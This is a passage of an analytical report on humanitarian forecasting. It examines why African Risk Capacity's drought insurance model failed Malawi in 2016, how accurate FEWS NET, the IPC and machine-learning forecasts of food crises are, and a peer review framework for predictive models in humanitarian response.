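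The payout was about 2% of the $395 million that the government and the UN estimated the response would cost. The maximum payout would have covered less than 8%, so Malawi would have had to seek most of the money elsewhere even if the model had been perfect. The policy could have provided money early, but the model's error prevented that.

### The wrong maize

African Risk Capacity (2016) attributed the failure to one assumption in the model, that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to a kind that matures in 90 days. According to Reeves, researchers found that about 60% of the maize planted was the faster-growing hybrid.

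The difference mattered because a three-week dry spell came when the faster-maturing maize was flowering. The rain that followed was too late for that maize, though it could still help a slower-maturing crop.

A longer growing season also makes the same dry spell look milder in the index. Suppose maize needs 40 mm of water every ten days and gets it all, except in two ten-day periods when it gets none. A 90-day crop needs 360 mm and gets 280 mm, so its index is 78%. A 130-day crop needs 520 mm and gets 440 mm, so its index is 85%. If the benchmark were 80% for both, only the 90-day crop would count as being in drought.

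When ARC corrected the maize setting, the estimate rose from 20,594 people to about 2 million. The $8.1 million payout implies a modelled cost of about $88.6 million, which corresponds to 2.1 million people.

### Why past droughts did not reveal the error

An ARC analysis cited by Reeves suggested that the specialists had concentrated on matching the model to past droughts instead of current farming. More farmers grew slow-maturing maize in earlier years, so assuming they grew it would have caused fewer problems when the model was tested against those years. Those tests could not detect the later switch to fast-maturing maize.

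In the same analysis, ARC acknowledged that the water index had inaccuracies and suggested that they usually offset one another, but that in 2016 they had all skewed the result in the same direction. If so, a good match with past droughts was partly luck, because the specialists could have had several settings wrong and still reproduced the historical totals.

A field check before the season would probably have exposed the maize problem. The survey found that farmers in every region had been moving to faster-maturing varieties for four seasons. According to e-Pact, the government had also expected an El Niño, advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize and given free hybrid seed to about 1.8 million people. The seed programme therefore contributed to the error in a model used by another part of the government. ARC said the data had not been available when the specialists chose the settings,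 but agricultural field staff could have told them what farmers were planting. Some members of the working group later said the group had not consulted those staff enough.

Such a check would have given the specialists a reason to run the model with 90-day maize and see how much the result changed, though it could not have predicted a dry spell at flowering time. A second check after planting would have been even better, since farmers can change their minds once the rains begin.

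### Was it only the maize?

According to ARC, its investigation confirmed that the technical engine was "a robust modelling platform" and that an input was wrong. ARC also said the satellite rainfall agreed with Malawi's ground measurements. Some members of the working group told e-Pact they had found a correlation of only 60% between the two and would not yet have recommended buying a policy. Others accused them of avoiding blame for the settings they had helped to choose.

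e-Pact concluded that the maize assumption was probably a significant cause but could not confirm that it was the whole explanation. The model had used an average growing season for three common kinds of maize, which made the mismatch less extreme than a simple confusion of fast and slow varieties. The researcher's report, which ARC did not publish, also found low yields among both fast and slow varieties. If so, the model was wrong even about the crop it was supposed to represent. This conflicts with ARC's account, as reported by Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*, that the slow maize survived.

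Heat is probably part of the explanation. The model did not use the season's actual temperatures, although hot weather dries out soil and plants faster. In the survey, 53% of farmers said heat had made the dry spells worse, and 47% said it had damaged their crops directly.

Reeves lists further gaps:

- The model assumed that maize would start growing after any ten-day period with 20 mm of rain, even if a dry spell followed immediately.
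- It did not allow for a water shortage doing more harm at some stages of growth than at others.
- Its benchmark came from only the previous five seasons, most of them drier than the long-term average. This made poor rainfall look normal nearly everywhere.
- It left out rising food prices and the lasting effects of earlier droughts and floods.

The first three gaps could make the model misjudge the drought itself, so they are flaws even in a model meant only to measure drought. The last gap concerns what the policy was meant to cover. A government can reasonably insure against poor rain alone, as long as its ministers understand that the policy won't cover hunger from other causes.

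Reeves also calls the model a "black box" whose results most people had to take on trust. e-Pact found general agreement that the model was too complicated for most people to use, and that ARC's own specialists did much of the work. In May 2017, six months after the payout was announced, Reeves could still find no detailed public analysis of how different assumptions would have changed the result.

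ARC rejected ActionAid's findings and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts on the model, according to VOA. It also told Climate Home News that its payout had filled a significant gap in the response and that insurance was never meant to be a "panacea". Both sides had an interest in how the failure was explained, since a faulty input was less damaging to ARC's product than a faulty model, and ActionAid was campaigning for governments to spend money on things other than insurance.

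The payout depends on both the model's engine and its inputs, so the distinction between them matters much less to a government that bought the policy than to whoever has to repair the model.

The corrected figure of 2 million does not show that the repaired model works, because ARC changed the setting after everyone knew there had been a severe drought. According to Reeves, an earlier ARC analysis had found that switching to hybrid maize raised the estimate, but not enough for a payout. A Malawian newspaper reported in September 2016 that the finance minister had spoken of an agreed payment of $4 million, which suggested bargaining. ARC denied any negotiation and said it had only agreed to change the crop.

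### The World Bank's sensitivity study

ARC's managers asked the World Bank to review the model. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness* (Bavandi, 2017) reports a five-day analysis carried out between November 2016 and January 2017. The analysis changed the original settings for Malawi one at a time and then in combination, and recalculated the losses for 1984 to 2016.

The length of the maize season was the largest source of uncertainty for Malawi. In years with large losses, a realistic change to a single setting could move the estimate by about $115 million, compared with an average estimate of $78 million. Most changes lowered the estimates, but shortening the maize season for 2015/16 raised the estimate greatly, so ARC could not have fixed the problem by adding a standard margin to every result.

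When Bavandi combined several changes, about two-thirds of the results for large-loss years fell within $50 million of the original estimate. Malawi's policy would have paid about $5 million for a modelled cost of $78 million, nothing for $28 million, and about $19 million for $128 million. Reasonable people could therefore have chosen slightly different settings and arrived at very different payouts for the same weather.

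The study tested the model's precision, meaning how stable its results are when its inputs change, but not its accuracy, meaning how close those results are to what happened. A model that reported 20,000 people affected whatever its inputs would be perfectly precise but useless. Bavandi does make one comparison with history, finding that in large-loss years the model's estimates under the original settings differed from recorded losses by an average of $10 million, or 13%. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so this figure could not rule out a failure like the one in 2016.

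ARC also helped choose the range of settings, and by then it knew about the 90-day maize. Still, the review took only five days, and a similar one before the sale could have shown Malawi which assumption to check first.

### Automation bias or a contract?

The people closest to the model in 2016 compared its output with conditions in the fields, found that it was wrong and refused to sign, so they did not show automation bias. The first decision not to pay followed from the contract, which tied the payout to the model's figure. According to e-Pact, field checks were not part of that decision. ARC compared the model with other evidence afterwards.

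Apart from the delay that a general right to reopen results would cause, ARC had a financial reason to hold to the contract. It buys its own insurance, called reinsurance, to cover large payouts. *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling* (Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber, 2020) reports that the reinsurers were still using the original settings, so they did not cover the $8.1 million. ARC had to pay the money itself, which left less for its other members.

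The contract made no provision for a plainly wrong result. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. There was also no separate fund for cases in which the model missed a real drought. Malawi's officials could spot the error within weeks but had no agreed way to get it corrected. Seven months passed between their refusal to sign and ARC's announcement.

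The decision to buy the policy is stronger evidence of over-reliance. Some members of the working group said they were not yet satisfied with the model and had no chance to advise against the purchase. Other participants said that the group had reached agreement and that its members were present when senior officials decided. Whichever account is right, there had been a warning the year before, when the World Bank declined to help pay for a policy because it doubted that Malawi was ready to make an informed decision based on the model.

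The failure therefore came mainly from a contractual commitment to a model that nobody had tested well enough. It is less clear whether automation bias contributed to the purchase. Officials may have trusted the model too much, but they may also have bought the policy for political reasons or because donors were promoting insurance. Several officials told Reeves that they had advised against the policy as poor value for money. Staff were already questioning the model in April 2016, so training them to question computers would not have solved the problem then.

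### What changed afterwards

Malawi did not buy a policy for the following season. It later returned, and by 2020/21 its model had different settings:

| Setting | 2015/16 | 2020/21 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize growing season | 120–140 days | 100 and 120 days |
| Rain needed for sowing | 20 mm in ten days | 20 mm in ten days, then at least 5 mm in each of the next two ten-day periods |
| Benchmark | Median of 5 years | Median of 10 years |
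| Cost of helping one person | $42 | $42 |

The new sowing rule and the longer benchmark address two of the gaps Reeves identified, which suggests that the maize setting was not the only one that needed attention.

ARC also publishes season-end reports that compare the model's results with outside evidence. For 2020/21, Africa RiskView estimated that drought had affected about 80,000 people, too few for a payout. Rainfall had been 168% of normal, and FEWS NET also expected an above-average harvest. The agreement is reassuring, but it was easy to achieve in such a wet season. The season could have exposed a false alarm, but only a dry one can show whether the model would again miss a drought, as it did in 2016. ARC also wrote the report itself, so the evaluation is not independent.

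Kramer and colleagues report that ARC has since adopted principles for measuring, explaining and managing basis risk. But when they compared modelled costs with historical ones, they found a fairly high correlation in some countries, such as Senegal and Zimbabwe, and a low or very uncertain one in many others. They had only one historical figure for Ghana. Their study was funded on ARC's behalf, which makes the unfavourable results more credible.

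Malawi's later policies have paid out in several dry seasons. ARC paid $14.2 million after the driest season since 1981, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *African Risk Capacity to pay out $14.2mn in Malawi drought cover*. In August 2024 the government received $11.2 million for an El Niño drought, to help feed about 235,000 households, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*. For 2024/25 it received about $3.4 million. Of this, $311,037 came from a new policy meant to pay before a drought reached its worst, according to Artemis' *ARC pays out $3.3m as Malawi’s parametric drought insurance triggers*.

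This is a better record than in 2016, because the policies did pay when drought came. But a policy pays when the modelled cost crosses a threshold, even if the estimate is far from the real need. In 2024/25 Africa RiskView estimated that drought could affect up to 9 million people in Malawi, according to Capacity4dev. Under the 2015 terms, Malawi would have received the full $30 million for that number of people, about nine times what it did receive. The small payout does not prove another error, since the later policy had its own terms and 9 million was an upper limit, but payouts alone can't establish whether the model has improved.

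Malawi's return to the scheme does not show that it now trusts the model, since the African Development Bank has helped pay its premiums, according to ReliefWeb. African Risk Capacity's *Process Evaluation to Help Countries Improve Their Operational Plan and Implementation* (2024) includes a survey of 399 people who received aid from the 2022 payout, but it examined how the aid was delivered, not whether the model was accurate. The model still needs prospective validation in dry seasons against losses recorded on the ground.

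## What outside evaluations of crisis forecasts have found

Nearly all outside tests of large hunger-forecasting systems concern FEWS NET. It publishes both its projections and its later assessments of the same areas, so anyone can compare the two.

FEWS NET's projections come from analysts, so an agency has good reason to rely on an automated model instead only if the model is more accurate than those projections, or nearly as accurate at a much lower cost.

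### FEWS NET's accuracy in Africa

The evaluators all use roughly the same method. They compare the IPC phase that FEWS NET projected for an area with the phase it later assigned, and count how often the two match.

*How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) evaluated FEWS NET's food security forecasts for Ethiopia from January 2011 to June 2017. Accuracy was high overall but lower in the north-east, where hunger is more common, and it fell significantly during the 2015/16 El Niño. Results were mixed for areas moving from food security into crisis. *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) extended the work to the Greater Horn of Africa and found that uncertainty in weather forecasts mattered twice as much as conflict for FEWS NET's overall accuracy.

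In *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, Backer and Billing (2021) assessed the network's (FEWS NET's) projections for 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020. They divided the map into half-degree squares, each about 55 km across at the equator, and found that the projections were right 84% of the time. Accuracy dropped sharply as food insecurity worsened, and wrong projections more often overstated than understated the hunger FEWS NET later recorded.

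Backer and Billing's abstract gives 84% as FEWS NET's accuracy for all phases, but *Five levels of famine prevention* (Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell, 2024) describes it as the accuracy in identifying crises of Phase 3 or above. A system can reach 84% overall by being right about the many areas that are not in crisis. *Five levels of famine prevention* also reports that accuracy was only 29% when FEWS NET forecast famine, and suggests that some of those forecasts prompted aid that prevented the famine.

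*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* covers 24 African countries and Yemen, using reports from 2016 onwards. Instead of grid squares, it uses the same areas as FEWS NET, which are the overlaps between districts and livelihood zones (areas where people get their food and income in similar ways). A large zone with a single crop therefore counts once instead of filling dozens of squares. Average accuracy was 78%, and 98.7% of the errors were off by only one phase. A one-phase error can still be serious, since aid often depends on whether an area is classified as Phase 2 or Phase 3.

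Accuracy varied widely between countries, from about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon to 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. Uganda is food secure most of the time, so a forecast of Phase 1 there is nearly always right. In South Sudan, the evaluators attribute most of the errors to fighting, which can break out with little warning. In Somalia, accuracy was among its lowest in late 2019, when forecasters misjudged the rains. After a long drought, far more rain fell than usual, and flash floods drove people from their homes.

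The largest drop in accuracy came in projections made in the summer of 2020. FEWS NET overestimated the immediate effect of COVID-19 on hunger and projected Phase 4 in parts of Yemen and Sudan where it did not occur. Accuracy from 2020 onwards was about 3% lower than in 2017–2019, even though more data had become available.

### A two-point lead over persistence

The same evaluation compares FEWS NET with three rules that need no analysts at all:

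| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| Same phase as the last period (persistence) | 76% |
| The worse of the last two periods | 74% |
| Same phase as this season last year | 67% |

FEWS NET was the most accurate on average, but only two points more accurate than persistence. Its accuracy also varied less than that of the rules. The seasonal rule was right only 53% of the time in its worst period.

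Accuracy counts a correct forecast that a quiet district will stay quiet the same as a correct forecast of a new crisis. Persistence, which assumes that conditions won't change, can never predict a new crisis. The two-point difference in accuracy may therefore understate the value of a network that cost $64 million in 2024.

Suppose there are 1,000 areas, and persistence, which assumes that no area changes phase, is right in 760. Then 760 areas kept their phase and 240 changed. FEWS NET is right in 780. If it wrongly projected a change in 76 of the stable areas, it was right about the other 684 and about 96 of the 240 that changed, or 40%. If it never wrongly projected a change, it was right about all 760 stable areas but only 20 of those that changed, or 8%.

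Both possibilities fit the published averages, but a planner would probably prefer the system that predicts 40% of changes, even with the extra false alarms. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to score areas that changed separately from areas that didn't, and preferably also separate those that got worse from those that improved.

The averages also give every area equal weight, whether it has ten thousand people or a million. The evaluators suggest measuring the share of households classified correctly instead.

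### FEWS NET and the IPC in Somalia

The IPC also makes projections, by consensus among governments, UN agencies and charities. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, by Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), compares the forecasting skill of FEWS NET and the IPC using data for Somalia from 2017 to 2025. The researchers believe it is the first such comparison. FEWS NET's projections matched its later assessments in 61.8% of cases, and the IPC's matched in 64.5%.

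This does not show that the IPC forecasts better. The two systems publish on different schedules, so the researchers had to match projections with assessments differently. They scored a FEWS NET projection for February to May against the February assessment, but an IPC projection for the same months against the June assessment, after the projected period had ended. They had 24 pairs for FEWS NET and 12 for the IPC, and the IPC data have a gap from June 2021 to July 2022, during a long drought. They also scored each system against its own later assessments, so neither figure measures agreement with an outside standard.

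The figures from different evaluations are no easier to compare with one another:

| Evaluation | Places and years | Unit scored | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | 25 African countries, 2009–2020 | Half-degree square | 84% |
| *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | District and livelihood zone | 78% |
| Seyffer and colleagues, FEWS NET | Somalia, 2017–2025 | District | 61.8% |
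| Seyffer and colleagues, IPC | Somalia, 2017–2025 | District | 64.5% |

Most of the difference in the last column probably comes from the country rather than from a decline in FEWS NET's forecasting. Somalia is one of the hardest places to forecast, and FEWS NET's accuracy there was 57% in the 2024 evaluation.

In Somalia, FEWS NET and the IPC both projected too high a phase more often than too low a one. FEWS NET's projections were too high in 26.6% of cases and too low in 11.6%, while the IPC's were too high in 22.0% and too low in 13.6%. When either system projected Phase 3 or 4, it was right less than half the time. Projections of Phase 4 were followed by a lower phase more often than by Phase 4.

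That may still be a sensible way to forecast, since acting on warnings can be worthwhile even when most are wrong. But an agency has to know how often the warnings are wrong before it sets a trigger, and this rate differs between the two systems. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET placed 20–30% of projected months in Phase 4 or worse, while the IPC placed at most 10% there. A trigger set at Phase 4 would have fired much more often on FEWS NET's projections than on the IPC's.

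In 2024 the IFRC approved a drought plan for Somalia that releases money only when both a drought forecast and an index of FEWS NET's projections pass their thresholds. If FEWS NET stops reporting and the IFRC substitutes the IPC's projections without changing the threshold, the plan could become much less likely to release money, even though families would face the same risk.

### Machine learning against persistence

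The broadest test of machine learning comes from Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*. They assembled monthly data on 80 countries, including rainfall, conflict, prices and displacement, and built models to forecast whether an area would be in Phase 3 or worse three, six and nine months later. One set of models predicted the phases assigned by FEWS NET, and another predicted those assigned by the IPC and its West African counterpart, the Cadre Harmonisé.

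Machefer and colleagues tested their own models, so their evaluation is not independent, but it is careful. They always trained on earlier months and tested on the following four, moving forward through time, which avoids the worst faults of random splitting. They published their data and code. They also disclosed a small data leak. They had filled gaps in the economic data using the whole series, so some filled-in values may reflect later months.

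Two models did best. HistXGBoost combines many simple decision trees, and TabPFN is a general-purpose model that other researchers had already trained to work with tables. At three months, they compared with persistence as follows:

| | Persistence | HistXGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC phases: accuracy | 84% | 85% | 87% |
| IPC phases: Brier score | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| FEWS NET phases: accuracy | 90% | 87% | 90% |
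| FEWS NET phases: Brier score | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Both models were one to three percentage points more accurate than persistence on IPC phases. On FEWS NET phases, TabPFN matched persistence and HistXGBoost was less accurate. Machefer and colleagues also looked separately at areas whose crisis status had changed at some point, where a model has more chance to be useful. In those areas, on FEWS NET phases, persistence scored 0.74 and both models scored 0.72 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. These gaps are small compared with the variation in scores between test periods.

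Machine learning models have better Brier scores than persistence, but Machefer and colleagues point out that part of this advantage comes from how the score is calculated. A persistence forecast is always yes or no, so it receives the full penalty whenever it is wrong, while a model can give a probability in between and receive a smaller penalty.

It is possible to estimate how much the hedging is worth. Suppose persistence gave a 90% chance of crisis to areas that were last in crisis and 10% to all others. On FEWS NET phases, where it is right 90% of the time, its Brier score would be

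0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

That is better than HistXGBoost's 0.10 and close to TabPFN's 0.08. The same adjustment on IPC phases, using 84% and 16%, gives about 0.13. Both models still do clearly better than that, so the improvement on IPC phases is real.

None of these figures shows that machine learning beats the analysts. TabPFN's 90% and FEWS NET's 78% aren't comparable, because FEWS NET was scored on choosing the right phase out of five, and TabPFN only on whether an area would be in crisis. The second task is easier. Persistence scored 90% on it here, compared with 76% on the five-phase task in the 2024 evaluation, though the countries and years also differ.

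Machefer and colleagues also tried to forecast Phase 4 or worse, and to forecast which areas would deteriorate into crisis. These are the outcomes planners most need to predict, but the models did worst on them. Neither forecast worked satisfactorily, because there were too few positive cases, making up less than 5% of the total in half of the test periods.

The strongest argument for these models is that some can still make forecasts where the last assessment is missing, which persistence can't do. When Machefer and colleagues withheld the previous phase from the models that tolerate missing data, no score fell by more than seven points. Because assessments are disappearing for lack of money, this ability could matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

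Even when a model forecasts well, an agency can also misdirect its money by treating the model's most useful inputs as causes of crises. The level of food prices was the most useful input for prediction, but Machefer and colleagues found that it had no detectable effect on the chance of a crisis three months later. They estimated that outbreaks of fighting, which were among the least useful inputs, raised that chance by about two to five percentage points.

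### Afghanistan's two scores

HistXGBoost scored 0.963 for Afghanistan when it predicted IPC phases but 0.404 when it predicted FEWS NET phases, so a model's score can depend heavily on which set of phases it predicts.

These scores are PR-AUCs, or areas under the precision-recall curve. Lowering a model's threshold to catch more crises usually reduces its precision. The PR-AUC is roughly the model's average precision as the share of crises it catches rises from none to all. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of cases that are crises, so a high score is easy to get where nearly every case is a crisis.

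In the IPC data, 90.7% of Afghan cases were crises, because the records begin in 2017 and cover a bad period. FEWS NET's records begin in 2011, and only 29.3% of its Afghan cases were crises. Random guessing would therefore have scored about 0.91 on the IPC data and 0.29 on FEWS NET's. The model scored higher on the IPC data but improved on random guessing by only about 0.06, compared with about 0.11 on FEWS NET's, although the IPC data also left much less room to improve.

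Machefer and colleagues attribute the gap between the scores to how common crises were in each dataset, not to a failure of the model. That is a fair explanation, but it doesn't show that the model was useful in Afghanistan. Giving every Afghan case in the FEWS NET data the same 29.3% probability would have produced a Brier score of 0.293 × 0.707, or about 0.21, which is better than the model's 0.29. On the IPC data, a constant 90.7% would have scored 0.084, slightly better than the model's 0.087.

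The comparison favors the constant forecast, since nobody could have known those averages beforehand. Still, a donor who read only that the model scored 0.96 in Afghanistan would greatly overestimate how well it can tell Afghan districts apart. The model compared better with a constant forecast in Kenya, where only 9.1% of cases in the FEWS NET data were crises. It scored 0.037, while a constant forecast would have scored about 0.083 (lower is better).

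### A direct comparison with the analysts

In an older study, *Predicting Food‐Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*, Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024) compared a machine-learning model with FEWS NET's own projections. They trained the model on more than 20 datasets for Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia from 2009 to 2019 and tested it on 2019 to 2022.

The model beat persistence in all three kinds of area studied. It did about as well as FEWS NET in areas where people mainly herd animals or combine herding with crops, but FEWS NET did considerably better in crop-farming areas, especially more than three months ahead. Since crop-farming areas made up 106 of the 213 districts and counties in the study, an agency could not have replaced FEWS NET's analysts with this model across the region.

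Busker and colleagues also counted crisis onsets, meaning moves from below Phase 3 to Phase 3 or worse. Three months ahead, the model predicted 20% of the 96 onsets in herding areas and between 20% and 50% of the 22 in mixed areas. They counted a crisis forecast even one period too early as an error. The model did better than a persistence forecast, which assumes no change and would have predicted none of these onsets. Still, an agency relying on the model alone in herding areas would have had no timely warning of about 77 crises.

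The model's worst errors were in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, where war broke out in November 2020. It had data on conflict but still greatly underestimated the hunger that followed. Newer models have since surpassed it, but Machefer and colleagues' results show that the onset of a crisis is still hard to predict.

### The World Bank's 80%

A World Bank model is in use in Somalia and Yemen. The leader of the team that built it wrote in Food Tank that it captures past crisis conditions with about 80% accuracy. The team planned to expand to 15 countries by 2026.

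The article mentions no outside test, so the 80% is the developer's own figure. It covers past crises, and the article does not say whether the team had used those crises to build the model. The team has been improving the model with the IPC, which may well help, but as a partner in the project the IPC is not an independent evaluator.

The 80% figure also has no baseline. In Machefer and colleagues' FEWS NET data, 96.4% of cases in Yemen were crises, so a program that always predicted a crisis would have been right 96.4% of the time. In Somalia, 35.5% were crises, so a program that never predicted one would have been right 64.5% of the time. The World Bank may define a crisis differently, but 80% could be a good result in Somalia and a poor one in Yemen. A government would need separate figures for each country, compared with those for a persistence forecast, to judge the result.

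### Forecasting wars that have not happened yet

Many of these difficulties arise because each team chooses its own countries, years and measures. A forecasting contest removes that choice. In the VIEWS challenge, every team forecast conflict deaths in the same countries and months, before those months began.

Teams had to give probabilities for different death tolls, not just a single number, so the scoring could penalise unjustified confidence as well as wrong guesses. If a major war broke out, a team that had given it a small chance would be penalised less than a team that had ruled it out.

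The contest matters for hunger forecasts because conflict explains many of their failures, including those in South Sudan and Tigray. It is also a useful model for testing them. Organisers could ask FEWS NET, the IPC and the machine-learning teams to forecast the same districts for the same month, add a persistence forecast, which assumes that conditions will not change, and score all the forecasts by the same rule. Public archives of dated forecasts, such as the one CERES keeps, would make this easier.

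Contests also have weaknesses. Few new wars start in a single year, so luck can decide the ranking. Most countries have no battle deaths in most months, so an entrant can do well on average by predicting peace and still miss the outbreaks that matter. A contest on hunger would have a further problem, because it would have to score entrants against IPC phases, which are classifications rather than something researchers can count, even imperfectly, as they do reported deaths.

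### Errors in the IPC phases themselves

An IPC phase is a group's judgement based on incomplete evidence. In 2022 the IPC commissioned four researchers, Lentz, Michelson, Baylis and Kim, to study how accurate its classifications were. According to EDGE Lab (2024), Baylis's research group, the team held that there is no true measure of accuracy because nobody can observe food insecurity directly, so they tested whether the classifications were consistent with the underlying data and the IPC's own guidance.

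University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity* describes a study whose main results appeared in *Nature Food* in 2025. Researchers examined nearly 10,000 local analyses conducted in 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. They also interviewed people at agencies that use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), who tended to assume that it exaggerated food insecurity.

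The evidence suggested that the IPC undercounts people in Phase 3 or worse. The researchers found an unusual cluster of areas just below the 20% threshold for classifying an area as Phase 3, in several countries with different levels of hunger. If analysts were simply reporting what they found, there should be no such cluster on either side of the threshold. The researchers also made their own estimates from the same data and counted 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million is more than one in five of the people in the researchers' count.

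The 293.1 million figure is also an estimate, and different assumptions would change it. The clustering of areas just below the crisis threshold is harder to dismiss. Analysts were more likely to place an area there when their indicators conflicted, which suggests that they were being cautious about declaring a crisis.

A model trained on IPC phases reproduces this caution. If analysts tend to put a certain kind of district in Phase 2 when its families are really in Phase 3, the model will do the same. It will still score well, because the usual tests compare its forecasts with the same analysts' classifications and so can't detect the shared error.

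The undercount may also explain some of FEWS NET's apparent pessimism. If later assessments in Somalia were too low, some of the projections that Seyffer and colleagues counted as too high may have been right. The *Nature Food* study examined the IPC's assessments, not FEWS NET's, but the two gave Somalia almost the same average phase over the period, 2.28 and 2.26. According to EDGE Lab, the commissioned study found no systematic over- or under-prediction when it compared the IPC's projections with the IPC's later assessments in general, but both could have been too low.

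One partial remedy is to test a model against more than one source, as Machefer and colleagues did with FEWS NET and the IPC, though the two share much of their evidence. Another is to use survey measures of what families eat or how they cope with shortages, but each of these captures only one aspect of hunger. Tulane University (2025) compared the IPC with CARI, the World Food Programme's own measure, in 1,044 areas of 11 countries and found only moderate agreement. The same forecasts could therefore score considerably better or worse depending on the measure used.

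Forecasting the percentage of people in Phase 3 or worse, instead of the phase, would also help. A forecast of 19% for an area that turns out to be at 21% would then count as a two-point error instead of a missed crisis. Checking forecasts against new field surveys would be better still, but surveys are slow and expensive, and funding for them is shrinking.

### When aid makes a good warning look false

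Aid also makes forecasts harder to evaluate, because a warning that helps prevent a crisis looks like a false alarm. Michelson said of the IPC's analyses that "if they are correct, they are in a sense always wrong".

Suppose a model warns of a crisis in 100 districts, and that 80 of them would reach Phase 3 without help. Agencies send food, which keeps 24 of the 80 out of Phase 3. That leaves 56 real crises. The indicators conflict in eight of these, and cautious analysts place them in Phase 2. The official record then shows 48 crises:

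| | Districts | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| Would have reached Phase 3 without aid | 80 | 80% |
| Reached Phase 3 despite aid | 56 | 56% |
| Recorded as Phase 3 | 48 | 48% |

The model was right in 80 out of 100 districts, but an evaluator using the record would conclude that it was wrong more often than right.

The damage gets worse if a developer trains the next model on that record, because the new model will estimate a 48% chance of crisis for districts like these. If donors then cut the aid, the true chance returns to 80% while the model's estimate stays at 48%. An agency that acts only above 50% would leave all 100 districts without early help.

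Evaluators could use FEWS NET's data to correct for this. Busker and colleagues explain that its maps put an exclamation mark over areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without significant food aid. In the example, if FEWS NET marked all 24 districts that aid had protected, an evaluator could add them back and count 72 correct warnings, though this would still leave out the eight misclassified districts.

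The correction can introduce errors of its own, because the mark is another judgement by analysts, often the same ones who made the projection. The projection may also have allowed for aid already, since FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* includes the likely responses of various actors among the things analysts consider. If an analyst projected Phase 2 on the assumption that food aid would arrive, and it did, the projection was right, but an evaluator who raised the outcome to Phase 3 would count it as wrong. Forecasters can prevent this by publishing how much aid each projection assumes.

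Evaluators can also compare districts that received aid after a warning with districts that did not. If aid explains the false alarms, they should be more common where it arrived. But agencies try to send aid to the worst places first, so the districts without it may have been safer from the start. Other districts may have received no aid because fighting kept out both aid workers and the surveyors who would have recorded the crisis.

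It is also easy to excuse almost any false alarm by saying that aid prevented the crisis. Backer and Billing found that differences in humanitarian response appeared to be connected with FEWS NET's accuracy, which supports the idea that aid prevents some projected crises but doesn't show how large the effect is. Seyffer and colleagues think it was small in Somalia, because agencies there had taken little anticipatory action. That reasoning is too narrow, because ordinary food aid can also prevent a projected crisis, and the World Food Programme was feeding about two million people a month in Somalia before the cuts. But some of the errors may have a simpler explanation. In Seyffer and colleagues' data, the largest overestimates came towards the end of major droughts or just after them, when forecasters seem to have expected the effects to last longer than they did.

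## Peer review, documentation and disclosure of models

FEWS NET publishes its work, so outside researchers can check its record. Most developers of humanitarian models release much less. The main attempt to open these models to scrutiny is a peer review process at the Centre for Humanitarian Data, the OCHA office that also set the drought trigger for Honduras. Outside experts examine a model and the plans for using it, and record the weaknesses they find. They may never run the model on new data, which external validation requires.

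### The 2019 draft

At a workshop held by the Centre for Humanitarian Data in April 2019, the Centre's partners asked for some form of quality assurance and suggested that the Centre organise it. Dani Poole, a research fellow, spent that June and July working out how. In an article for the Centre, Poole described interviewing more than 20 data scientists, ethicists and decision-makers, and looking at checklists from biomedical research and the reports insurers must file when they base their rates on a predictive model.

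The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), a draft for consultation, gives three reasons for reviewing models. Aid agencies had no common standard for judging a model's technical quality. The specialists who build models may not consider how a false alarm or a miss affects people. And a good forecast is useless to an agency that lacks the mandate or money to act on it.

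The draft process had three steps:

1. Readiness check. The organisation submitting a model, called the client, has a call with a member of the Centre's staff, called the moderator. The client explains what the model predicts, who funded it and what action it will inform, and states whether reviewers may see the code and data.
2. Review. The moderator recruits three unpaid experts to examine the model's technical quality, its ethics and its relevance to humanitarian work.
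3. Report. The moderator brings the reviewers together, writes up their findings and sends them to the client in private. The client may revise the submission, and decides whether to publish anything.

The Centre expected a review to take one to two months. An agency that planned to use somebody else's model could also submit it.

### The checklists and the ethical matrix

The technical checklist covers where the data came from, what period they cover, when and how the developer measured each input, and how the developer filled gaps and split the data for training and testing. The reviewer also reads the code and, where possible, reruns it to check whether it gives the same results.

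Some of these questions check for faults that cause leakage. A reviewer who asks when each input was measured should notice if a hunger model uses food deliveries from the month it is predicting. The question about missing values covers the step that went wrong in three of the civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined. But those errors showed up only in the code and data, so rerunning the code is the most valuable part of the technical review.

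The humanitarian relevance checklist is more practical. It covers whether the output fits government policy, whether any fund uses it, whether local organisations could act on it, and whether anyone has compared it with conditions on the ground.

The ethical matrix, which the Centre adapted from the work of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, is a grid. Each row is a group with something at stake, such as the affected population, the host government, donors or the modellers. Each column is a concern: inaccuracy, false alarms, misses, transparency, gaming and bias. The reviewer fills in each cell with the client and colours it good, worrisome or bad. For a drought trigger, a small part of a completed matrix might look like this:

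| | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Affected families | Receive help in an ordinary season (good) | Receive no early help in a drought (bad) |
| Donor | Pays for a drought that does not come (worrisome) | Pays more for emergency aid later (worrisome) |
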